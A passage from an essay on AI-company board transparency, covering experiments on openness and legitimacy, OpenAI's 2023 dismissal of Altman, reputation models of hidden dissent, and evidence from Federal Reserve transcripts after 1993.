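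Openness can serve one of these without the other. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model described earlier, published its committee's full record. Readers could then judge whether three directors had good grounds for overruling the fourth. Many would presumably also trust the company less after learning that it released the model four weeks before its engineers could close a known gap. That loss of trust would be a sign that the disclosure had worked. De Fine Licht and Naurin make a similar point about corruption, where a fall in perceived legitimacy may be a very good thing.

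Decision-makers who only appear to be open may still gain some of the goodwill that openness brings. A company could therefore become more trusted without justifying its decisions.

This matters when someone proposes a disclosure rule, because helping the public judge directors can conflict with gaining its trust. An advocate who wants the public to judge directors should be content if trust falls for a good reason, but a company that publishes its reasons to gain trust has cause to stop as soon as trust falls.

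### What people exposed to a risk are owed

The argument for a duty to give reasons starts from the fact that some of the people at risk never agreed to bear that risk. If Larch helps a criminal break into a hospital's file-transfer program, the patients suffer even if they have never used an AI model. They have no contract with the developer, no share in its revenue and no vote for its directors. Directors who judge the risk acceptable are accepting it partly on those patients' behalf. The patients can reasonably ask why, and the directors can't justify the decision to them with reasons they can never see.

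Philosophers usually make this argument about governments. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, applied a version of it to American health insurers, many of them private companies, which have to refuse to pay for some treatments. Under their standard, "accountability for reasonableness", an insurer must publish its decisions and the grounds for them, and fair-minded people must be able to see those grounds as relevant. Patients must have a way to challenge a decision and have it revised, and someone must enforce these requirements. The standard doesn't require the insurer to open its meetings.

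One reply is that a private company owes the public only safe conduct. A car maker owes drivers and pedestrians working brakes, and good reasoning in a board memorandum doesn't make the brakes work any better. If the brakes fail, injured people can sue regardless of what the board said about them. If they work, the board wronged nobody by discussing them in private. On this view, legislatures can require companies to explain their decisions, but until they do, a company may keep its deliberations private.

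The reply is persuasive where outsiders can recognise safe conduct. Brakes have technical standards, test procedures and a long record of accidents, but advanced AI models have much less of this. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, its framework had not yet set out the safeguards such a model needed, so "safe" meant roughly what the people deciding thought was safe enough. Their reasons were among the few things an outsider could have assessed before any harm occurred. The right to sue afterwards is also worth less if the harm is very large, since the company may be unable to pay.

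But the reply does succeed against a broader demand to disclose the deliberation itself. A patient exposed to Larch needs to know that there is a gap, what limits the risk and why the company did not wait, but it is hard to see why she also needs to know which director asked which question. The best remaining reason to disclose the discussion is that the published reasons might not be the real ones. Larch's developer could publish a sound case for release that omits the rival's launch date, which the dissenter said was the only reason anyone had given for not waiting. Somebody has to compare the published reasons with the record to catch that, but it need not be the general public.

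### Experiments on reasons and open doors

Researchers have run experiments to test whether openness makes people more likely to accept a decision. The best-known are by Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, and her co-authors. They used vignettes, short invented accounts of how someone made a decision. They varied a detail, such as whether the meeting was open, and assigned the versions to participants at random. If the groups' answers differed, the detail was probably the cause.

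De Fine Licht and Naurin describe an experiment in which upper secondary students read about a school conference and rated how fair the procedure was. At the conference, the principal and representatives of students and teachers decided the rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. The experiment had five versions.

| Version | What the students read | Result |
|---|---|---|
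| Closed, no reasons | The conference met in private and announced its decisions. | Students found this less fair than every other version. |
| Closed, reasons afterwards | The representatives met in private, then explained their reasons. | Fairer than the version without reasons. |
| Open, nothing shown | The representatives gave reasons, and students could watch the meeting by web camera. | No significant difference from private meetings with reasons. |
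| Open, bargaining shown | As above, with an extract in which the representatives made demands and threats to get a deal. | No significant difference from private meetings with reasons. |
| Open, deliberation shown | As above, but in the extract the representatives argued about the common interest and conceded good points. | Fairer than both closed versions and the open version with no extract. |

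Transparency about reasons accounted for most of the increase in acceptance. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Does transparency generate legitimacy* that decision-makers can gain significantly by carefully explaining afterwards what they decided behind closed doors. The right to watch the discussion had no detectable additional effect by itself. Process transparency increased acceptance further only when the students saw some of the discussion and it was close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument.

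The experiment's findings are easy to overstate, however. The 2010 account reports which differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were or how many students took part. The difference between the deliberation and bargaining extracts is not among the significant ones. The students also rated the fairness of the procedure, and someone can think a procedure is fair but still refuse to accept the resulting rule.

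The result for the bargaining version is discouraging for a board. A real discussion of a release would include some deliberation of the kind the students liked, but also advice on liability, questions about cost and perhaps a trade of one condition for another. If readers respond as the students did, publishing all this would make them no more likely to accept the decision than a careful statement of reasons would. Directors might also talk differently if they knew outsiders would read the transcript.

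The results of a second experiment were less favourable to openness. Ordinary citizens read newspaper articles about a health authority that had ended public funding for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to pay for more psychiatric care for adolescents. In some articles the decision was made by doctors and in others by politicians, with or without advice from a panel of citizens, and it was presented in a favourable or an unfavourable light. A control group learned only what the authority had decided, and it ended up with the most trust in health care institutions. Its trust was significantly higher even than that of people who had read a favourable account of a decision involving the citizens' panel.

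De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this as a taboo trade-off, a concept they take from the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People think that some values, such as money and human life, belong to different spheres of life, and find it offensive to weigh one against the other. Limited resources make such trade-offs unavoidable, and people are offended mostly when they are made explicitly. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argued more generally that transparency is less effective where decisions involve trade-offs over human life, death or well-being. According to Business of Government (2014), that study had more than 1,000 participants.

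Decisions about dangerous models belong in this group. One of the Larch directors asked what a month's delay would cost. A director who failed to ask would be doing the job badly, since a delay has real downsides, including for people who would have benefited from the model. But the question looks like an attempt to put a price on patients' safety when it is printed next to a sentence about hospitals. A statement of reasons that is honest about the trade-off has the same problem. The public may therefore receive either kind of disclosure less well than experiments on school phone rules suggest.

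A third study, de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, separated how open a procedure was from how open people thought it was. In its experiment with 1,099 participants, people who perceived political decision-making as transparent also judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their perceptions depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and less on how much the decision-makers had revealed. The actual degree of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

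If that result carries over to companies, a credible outsider who says that a board was open with them might do more for public acceptance than publishing detailed minutes. The public has some reason to trust an outsider who has read the board's papers and questioned the directors, but praise from someone who has seen nothing might raise acceptance among survey respondents just as much.

### Later tests

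The closest later test concerns regulators, which, like a safety committee, decide whether someone may continue an activity that could harm others. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults, a sample designed to represent the population. They assigned about 500 people to each of three agencies, which supervise financial markets, education and health care. In the vignettes, the agency first gave a rule-breaking organisation a second chance and later imposed a sanction.

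The control group read only a general description of the agency. The other four groups learned about the second chance and then the sanction. One of these groups was told nothing more, one also read an account of the process, one read the reasons, and one read both. Everyone then answered nine questions about their trust in the agency.

Across the three agencies, people who read about the decisions trusted the agency more than the control group did. The effect was small but clearly distinguishable from chance. What people read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust (partial eta-squared 0.020). Adding reasons made no significant difference overall compared with the other kinds of openness, and people told only the decision trusted the agency about as much as those also given an explanation.

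The effect of openness also differed by agency. Openness had no significant effect for the financial regulator. For the education inspectorate, reasons did raise trust more than the other kinds of openness, and participants thought its decision was the hardest of the three. Explanations may help most when people can see that a choice is difficult. But this result comes from one agency out of three, and the researchers had not predicted that the agencies would differ.

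The comparison with the control group has another weakness. Participants generally agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, so some of the extra trust among those who read about the sanction may have come from approval of the decision itself. An AI developer that published its reasons for holding a model back might see a similar rise in trust, but that would be weak evidence of how the public would receive its reasons for a contested release.

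A meta-analysis of 436 estimates from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government found a small positive average effect of 0.13. The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making, the kind at issue here. Surveys that ask people about both transparency and trust tend to produce more favourable results than experiments. Ripamonti, in a doctoral thesis, attributes part of this difference to measuring both from the same respondents. Someone who already likes a government may call it both open and trustworthy.

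Some later evidence is stronger. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, an experiment within a representative German panel study, addressed complaints about secrecy in negotiations over two transatlantic trade agreements. It found that secrecy reduced public support for the resulting policy in at least some circumstances. Secrecy may therefore reduce support more than openness increases it, particularly when people are already complaining about secrecy. The school experiment is consistent with this, since the closed meeting that gave no reasons clearly did worst.

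Acceptance also depends on whether people like the decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 vignette and field experiments on policy decisions, varying whether the decision was made by referendum, elected representatives or experts. They concluded that whether the outcome matched a person's preference was by far the strongest influence on acceptance.

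In their model, a procedure affects acceptance in two steps. It has to make people think the process was fair, and that belief has to make them more willing to accept the result. The total effect is the product of the two, so a good procedure can raise acceptance only a little even when both steps are reasonably strong. In a hypothetical case where a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3 units, and each unit of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 units, acceptance rises by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The outcome affects acceptance directly and also affects how people view the procedure, because those who lose tend to decide that the process was unfair.

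Esaiasson and colleagues also found no sign that fair procedures are especially helpful in getting people to accept a bad result, which is the effect a board announcing an unpopular decision would hope for. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two survey experiments on the general population, likewise found that people were much more willing to accept decisions that went their way. Neither study is mainly about transparency, so they don't show that giving reasons is useless, but they suggest that a good explanation will win over far fewer people than a different decision would.

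No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on the board of an AI company. Such boards differ from governments in a way that could matter, because voters can remove a government but the public can't remove a company's directors. De Fine Licht and Naurin warn that openness may produce frustration when people can't act on what they learn, and cite research in which people given a say but little influence reacted worse than people given no say. They also suggest that openness can cause resentment when it reveals how much power people have handed over without realising it. Someone who reads the minutes of a safety committee might learn for the first time that a few part-time directors set, or choose not to set, the level of risk everyone else faces.

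A useful test would show people different versions of a record like the Larch one. The versions would vary whether the company released the model or held it back, whether it gave reasons, whether it disclosed the dissent, and whether an outsider confirmed the account. Researchers would need to measure acceptance of the decision separately from trust in the company, because disclosing dissent could easily raise one and lower the other.

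### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Altman's dismissal as chief executive is the best-documented case of an AI developer's directors having to defend a decision to people who could overturn it. It was not a safety decision in the sense used here, but it partly concerned whether the directors could rely on what he told them about safety.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and then resigned from the company. In its announcement, OpenAI gave one sentence of explanation, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had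 hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the day after Altman's removal that it had not been a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, whom the directors brought in as interim chief executive, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Staff and the press had these two denials, but the directors gave no further explanation of what Altman had been less than candid about.

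On 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations despite many requests. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

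The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It said the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting on a short timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

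According to the same summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner's later account is hard to reconcile with the impression this gives, though perhaps not with the exact wording. On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Taylor said he was disappointed that she was revisiting the matter and pointed to WilmerHale's conclusions.

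Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gives an example of the safety problem in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. She reports that Altman told directors an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. A director could distrust a chief executive over an episode like this without believing that any product was unsafe, so the summary may be literally accurate and still omit what a reader interested in safety would most want to know. Without the full review, outsiders cannot tell whether or how WilmerHale weighed the episode.

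Sutskever, one of the four, gave sworn evidence in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Zico Kolter testified about the SSC. He described a 52-page memorandum he had written for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He had relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not shown the memorandum to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. He testified that the process had been rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

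### Would reasons have saved the decision?

The directors may have lost because they would not explain themselves. They had a 52-page memorandum supporting their decision but gave only a one-sentence explanation, and employees complained about the lack of evidence. The school experiment suggests that decisions made in private and without stated reasons are the hardest to defend.

Some of the people who knew the evidence best turned against the decision. Sutskever wrote the memorandum and voted for the dismissal, but within three days he had signed the employees' letter and publicly expressed regret for his part. Murati, who had supplied much of the material, also signed. If knowing the reasons did not keep these two behind the decision, a summary probably would not have persuaded 700 others. By then, however, both could see that the company might collapse. Disclosing the same facts on the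 Friday afternoon, before anyone had organised a revolt, might have had more effect.

Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever he had done. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees stood to lose more than they would ever again earn in a year. Their support for Altman fits the finding that people judge a procedure by whether they like its result. Equity can't be the entire explanation, because people also sign such letters out of loyalty or because everyone around them has signed. Toner said that staff had come to believe that either Altman would return or the company would be destroyed, and that some feared retaliation. None of these motives depends much on whether the directors were right about Altman.

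Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had no seat on the board and no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Without that offer, employees' threat to leave would have been much less credible. If the board had privately explained its decision to Microsoft's leaders on the first day and persuaded them to wait, that might have helped more than any public statement. But Microsoft had already committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and even after a good explanation it would still have wanted the company to keep running under the people it knew.

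Legal advice may have been a cause of the directors' silence. A detailed accusation can lead to a claim for defamation or wrongful dismissal, and according to press accounts, the directors told executives they could not go into detail for legal reasons. Hagey adds that they felt unable to reveal that Murati was a source, which would explain why they withheld the screenshots but not why they withheld everything. Toner had discovered the discrepancy over the GPT-4 approvals by asking for documents, and the directors knew firsthand how they had heard about ChatGPT. They could have described either episode without exposing a member of staff, although they might still have worried about being sued.

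Poor preparation explains more of the outcome than any other single factor, because it made the others worse. Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they feared Altman would undermine them if he found out. Secrecy before the vote may have been unavoidable, but even in secret the directors could have drafted a page of specific findings cleared by their lawyers, decided who would call Microsoft, and made sure the interim chief executive would stand by the decision. They first appointed Murati, who was soon working for Altman's return. Sutskever's testimony about the employees suggests the directors did not prepare for a revolt because they did not expect one.

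So reasons alone would probably not have saved the decision. Specific reasons, given on the first day to executives and Microsoft as well as to the public, would have improved the directors' chances, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much. They would have done more for legitimacy in the other sense, because employees and others with a stake in how OpenAI was run could have judged whether the directors had good grounds. Six months after Altman returned, Toner's account gave them some of the information they needed to do so.

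By contrast, Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to hold back a model and met no pushback, though it gave the public no reasons. Few people outside the company would have known there was anything to object to, and a delay harms employees and investors much less than the loss of a chief executive. The committee was also using a power that management already knew it had. If the people able to resist a decision have already accepted the procedure and lose little from the result, directors may not need to give public reasons to get it accepted. That is convenient for the company, but it leaves the people exposed to the model without a justification for the decision.

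## How openness changes what directors say

The experiments on acceptance gave people a finished decision and varied how much they learned about it. Directors on a real board would know in advance that outsiders were going to read the record, and they might prepare, argue and vote differently as a result. Their discussion could be better or worse than the private one it replaced. Economists have models of why either might happen, and an unusually good test came in 1993, when members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that the public would eventually read their words.

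### Discipline, conformity and displacement

Discipline is the extra effort people make when others can judge their work. One of the Larch directors asked whether the outside testers had examined the version the company would release, and learned that they had not. A director who had only skimmed the papers might not have thought to ask. A director who expects outsiders to see her questions has a reason to read the papers properly. In Bengt Holmström's model, the standard one in economics, people work harder when observers can measure their performance more accurately. The effect is strongest early in a career, when observers know least about the person.

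Conformity is the tendency to say what others say, or what people expect a sensible person to say. The Larch dissenter might have kept quiet if she expected the press to read her objection and find it alarmist. Such conformity is a form of candour loss, which is the information or dissent that directors or staff hold back because they expect outsiders to read their words. Some models predict the reverse when members know how good their own judgement is. The confident ones may exaggerate their disagreement to look clever, and the board could end up with more dissent than its members believe in.

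Displacement means that the real discussion moves somewhere without a record. For example, the chair phones each director the evening before the meeting, they settle the matter, and the meeting itself consists of prepared statements. A transcript of that meeting would be accurate, but the public would learn little from it. Any director the chair didn't call would also lose most of her influence.

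A rule that opens board meetings might lead directors to prepare better, but also to disagree less during meetings and have their frankest conversations in private.

### Seeing a vote without seeing the outcome

Whether openness produces conformity depends partly on what outsiders can see. Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, studied an expert (the agent) who wants to look competent and acts for someone else (the principal). Here, the agent could be a director and the principal the public. The principal always benefits from seeing the consequences of the agent's action, but seeing the action itself can hurt her, because the agent may ignore what he privately knows and do what an able agent would be expected to do.

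According to Prat, the agent then makes worse decisions, and the principal finds it harder to tell able agents from poor ones because they all behave alike. These harms to the principal arise only under certain conditions on the agent's private information. Seeing the agent's actions is worth more to the principal when she can also see their consequences.

An invented example shows how this could make a director hide a warning. A director must vote on whether a model is safe. Before seeing the evidence, everyone agrees that the chance it is safe is 0.8. Half of all directors are competent and always read the evidence correctly. The rest guess, and are right half the time. Nobody, including the director herself, knows which type she is. Observers assume that she votes according to her reading of the evidence, and she cares how competent they think she is.

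The table applies these assumptions to 200 cases, 40 with a dangerous model and 160 with a safe one.

| Director and model | Cases | Reads "unsafe" | Reads "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, dangerous model | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Competent, safe model | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Guessing, dangerous model | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Guessing, safe model | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 130 |

Suppose the director reads the evidence as "unsafe". The model is dangerous in 30 of the 70 cases with that reading, so the chance of danger has risen from 0.20 to 30/70, or 0.43. Most boards would want to hear that the risk had more than doubled, even though the model is still more likely to be safe than not.

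Suppose instead that observers see only her vote. Of the 70 "unsafe" readings, 20 come from competent directors, so observers put the chance that an "unsafe" voter is competent at 20/70, or 0.29. Of the 130 "safe" readings, 80 come from competent directors, so the chance for a "safe" voter is 80/130, or 0.62. Hiding the warning and voting "safe" therefore raises the director's expected reputation by 0.33. The observers' inference is reasonable. Most models are safe, so a director who raises an alarm is more likely than not to be wrong.

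When the vote is published only after the outcome is known, observers can check it against what happened. A director whose vote turned out to be wrong must have been guessing, so her rating is zero. A director whose vote turned out to be right has a rating of 0.67 whichever way she voted, because a competent director cast 20 of the 30 correct "unsafe" votes and 80 of the 120 correct "safe" votes.

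After her "unsafe" reading, the director thinks there is a 0.43 chance that the model is dangerous and a 0.57 chance that it is safe. If she votes honestly, she can expect a rating of 0.43 × 0.67 = 0.29. If she hides the warning, she can expect 0.57 × 0.67 = 0.38. The gain from hiding has fallen from 0.33 to about 0.095 because a false "safe" vote has become riskier, while an honest vote earns the same expected rating as before.

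Hiding the warning would still help a director's reputation somewhat, so a director who cared only about her reputation would hide it. Real directors presumably also care about the decision. Reputation would have to matter to such a director about three and a half times as much as under immediate publication before she hid the warning.

Observers might eventually notice that directors were hiding warnings. If every director voted "safe" regardless of the evidence, observers would learn nothing from a "safe" vote and would rate everyone at 0.50. But they could still rate a lone "unsafe" voter at 0.29 if they assumed that only someone with an "unsafe" reading would vote that way. Directors could therefore keep hiding warnings even though doing so no longer made them look good.

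The result also depends on how safe people think the model is beforehand. If they think it has a 0.95 chance of being safe, an "unsafe" reading raises the chance of danger from 0.05 to 0.14, and the gain from hiding the reading is 0.56. Waiting for the outcome reduces that gain only to 0.48, because the warning is still probably a false alarm. Delayed release would help least with the models everybody expects to be safe, where an unexpected warning might be especially useful. If people think the chance of safety is 0.5, directors have no reputational reason to hide anything.

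The example also assumes that the outcome becomes known however the director votes. If the board holds a model back, nobody may learn whether it would have caused harm, so directors who objected to its release get no credit for being right. A year without an accident doesn't prove that a released model was safe. Any rule that delays publication until the outcome is known would have to define the outcome, perhaps by later tests or misuse figures.

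### Committees that present a united front

The example has one director, but boards decide as groups. The economists Bauke Visser and Otto Swank modelled committees whose members want to be seen as good judges, and found that such members prefer to hide their disagreements. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), written with Job Swank, extends the idea to informal meetings.

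In that model, three people choose between making a change and keeping things as they are. Some members are able and always judge the change correctly. The others learn nothing useful from the evidence, and no member knows which type he is. Able members always agree, so any disagreement proves that at least one member isn't able. If half of members are able, each member's rating is 0.64 under the model's formulas when outsiders see all three agree. When they split two to one, the two in the majority stay at 0.50 and the dissenter falls to 0.17. Each member therefore wants to avoid being the dissenter, and the committee as a whole does better if outsiders never hear about the split.

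Private meetings allow the members to hide disagreement, but they can also distort the decision. Suppose a change is justified only if all three members privately favour it. Outsiders who see a change then infer that the committee was unanimous, and rate every member at 0.64. If they see no change, they suspect a disagreement and rate every member at 0.46. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes make the change when only two of the three favour it. A safety committee that requires every director to be satisfied before a release would face the same temptation, since each release would make its members look united and well informed.

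If outsiders could see everything the members said to each other, the problem would disappear. Once everyone's views are public, the decision can't improve anybody's reputation, so the committee may as well choose correctly. This is a stronger argument for openness than the general idea that people behave better when watched, but it holds only if the members can't also talk in private.

The members have a reason to meet privately beforehand. If all three attend, they settle their differences and all take the same position in the formal meeting, so the result is the same as under secrecy. The result is often worse if only two attend. Suppose that two favourable views out of three are enough to justify the change, and the two who meet disagree. To hide their disagreement, they both speak against the change in the formal meeting, and it fails even if the third member favours it, although his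 information would otherwise have settled the matter.

Swank and colleagues conclude that when a meeting is open and only some members meet beforehand, decisions are typically worse than those of a closed meeting. The closed meeting can do worse, however, when a change needs three favourable views and members care a great deal about their reputations. Openness also gives the public some ability to hold members to account, because the public sees any difference between those who met beforehand and those who did not.

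### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates and has eight regular meetings a year. When every seat is filled, it has 19 members, made up of seven governors based in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. All of them take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. Alan Greenspan was chair during the period discussed here.

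Fed staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Most members believed the staff later erased the tapes, which was true, but the staff also kept typed transcripts. Members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to become more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to future meetings in February 1995, but members had expected this since late 1993.

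Greenspan had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would turn to one-on-one discussions before meetings. Researchers seldom have access to discussions that participants expected to stay private, but the episode allowed them to test these predictions by comparing such discussions with what members said afterwards.

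Votes understated how often members disagreed with Greenspan. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 for whether each member agreed with his interest-rate proposal. According to her corrected figures, voting members spoke against the proposal 11.8% of the time, while official dissents made up 7.5% of votes. Members without a vote disagreed more often, at 19.3%. The original article put spoken disagreement at 28%, an error that other economists found.

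Meade suggests several reasons why a member might argue against a proposal and then vote for it. The member might consider the disagreement too small to justify a formal dissent, think that many dissents would weaken the institution, or speak mainly to influence the next decision. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. A company that published only its directors' votes could hide a comparable amount of disagreement.

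Meade and Stasavage (2008) used these data in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* and found that members voiced less dissent once they knew the public would read the transcripts. In the 2004 working version, they reported the effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its signal about future policy.

Swank and colleagues used counts from Meade's data to measure the size of the change. They compared the 32 meetings before 1993 with the 32 after it, excluding 1993 itself, and counted only voting members.

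| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Formal dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Formal dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Spoke against the chair's rate, then voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken dissent fell by 44% overall, by 71% among governors and by 29% among the regional presidents. This gap is consistent with discussion having moved to pre-meetings, because the governors worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and the presidents were scattered around the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan at first visited governors individually before meetings. Later he used a board meeting the day before, which the presidents did not attend. Meyer described it as "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared statements of the official meeting.

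But Meyer joined after the change, so his account doesn't establish that pre-meetings had become more common. The table has weaknesses too. Formal dissents fell by 63%, although the committee had published its votes even before 1993, so something besides the new visibility of individual views may have made members agree more. New governors joined in these years, and the numbers for governors are small. Swank and colleagues argue that monetary policy hadn't become simpler, since the committee changed rates ten times in the second period and five times in the first, but frequent changes aren't necessarily controversial.

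Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to deal with such problems by comparing members who attended the same meetings. They reasoned that newcomers should respond most to publication because they have the most reputation still to make. Shifts in the economy or the committee's general mood should affect newcomers and veterans alike, so the comparison would remove their effect. They measured experience by years worked in the Federal Reserve system. The main analysis covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving at the time.

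The researchers used software to count words, questions and numbers, and to sort what each member said into topics. They also separated the economic discussion from the policy discussion. In the economic discussion, members present views they have prepared over several weeks, so discipline should be easiest to see there. Conformity should be easiest to see in the policy discussion, where members respond to a proposal from Greenspan, the chair.

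The middle column below shows the average change among all members after publication. The last column shows the additional change among newcomers compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience. Both are percentages of the average before publication.

| Part of the meeting and measure | All members | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
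| Economic discussion: questions | No clear change | No clear difference |
| Policy discussion: numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy discussion: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the economic discussion, which is consistent with the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and disagreed less with Greenspan. The meetings seem to have become better informed but less conversational.

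Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later take up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after publication. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because colleagues would not have taken up the newcomers' topics if the newcomers had become less informative.

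That conclusion is less secure than the finding that behaviour changed. Influence here means an overlap of topics, which can't be used to tell whether the committee set better interest rates. A newcomer who had learned to anticipate Greenspan might also appear to influence him. The evidence on dissent depends on how it is measured. The 3.5% comes from software that estimates dissent from a member's choice of topics. With Meade and Stasavage's coding, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

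The discipline result also has a weak point. As a check, the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no significant effects, which is reassuring, but the estimate for numbers cited by newcomers in the economic discussion was about as large as it was for the actual date. They attribute this to noise. However, the main results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks between governors and the chair probably don't explain them.

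*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses the 1993 change to estimate what FOMC members would have done if they had not cared about their reputations at all. It finds that the desire to appear competent and unbiased improved decisions more than conformity and related distortions worsened them. But members cared about their reputations before 1993 too, so the result doesn't imply that publishing more of a discussion would improve decisions further.

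### From the Federal Reserve to an AI developer's board

The FOMC resembles a safety committee in some ways. Its members weigh uncertain evidence, their mistakes can harm people who had no say in choosing the members, and a dominant figure often proposes the decision. But most FOMC members are full-time experts. Regional presidents have their own economists and can bring facts to the meeting that the chair doesn't know.

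A part-time director of an AI developer has little of this and relies on the company's managers for information. Fear of embarrassment could make her read the papers more carefully, but she would still have only the test results that managers gave her. The discipline effect that Hansen and colleagues found would probably be weaker on such a board, unless its members had staff or outside experts working for them. It is unclear whether the SSC has either.

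Studies of company boards suggest that directors depend heavily on managers. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach examined the minutes of Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Management gave directors only one option on 99% of issues, and directors disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or a later update on about 8% of issues. This resembles Kolter's account of the SSC, in which questions and requests for data were more common than formal delays. If directors exert most of their influence through questions, it matters a great deal whether publication would discourage directors from asking them.

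At the Fed, questions fell sharply in the policy discussion, where members were responding to Greenspan and to one another, but did not clearly fall in the economic discussion, which includes the staff's presentations and members' questions about them. Asking an engineer how often a filter fails is more like questioning the Fed's staff. In an open meeting, a director might therefore keep asking managers about the evidence but become more reluctant to challenge a colleague who wants to release the model.

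Openness may also encourage directors to dissent rather than conform, if people who matter to their careers admire independence. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied the votes of independent directors at Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2012, when the companies had to disclose them. Directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent, and dissenters tended to be rewarded later with more board seats. Because all the votes were public, the study can't show how the same directors would have behaved in private.

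Directors of an AI developer might want to impress different people. Someone who hopes to join other company boards may want to seem reasonable to chief executives, while someone from AI safety research may want the respect of other researchers, many of whom would admire a vote to delay. Publishing the board's deliberations could make the first director too quiet and the second too quick to object. An established reputation should reduce both pressures, since outsiders would learn less about the director from any single vote. Directors can also be sued over their decisions, which gives them another reason to be cautious and helps explain why lawyers have so much influence over minutes.

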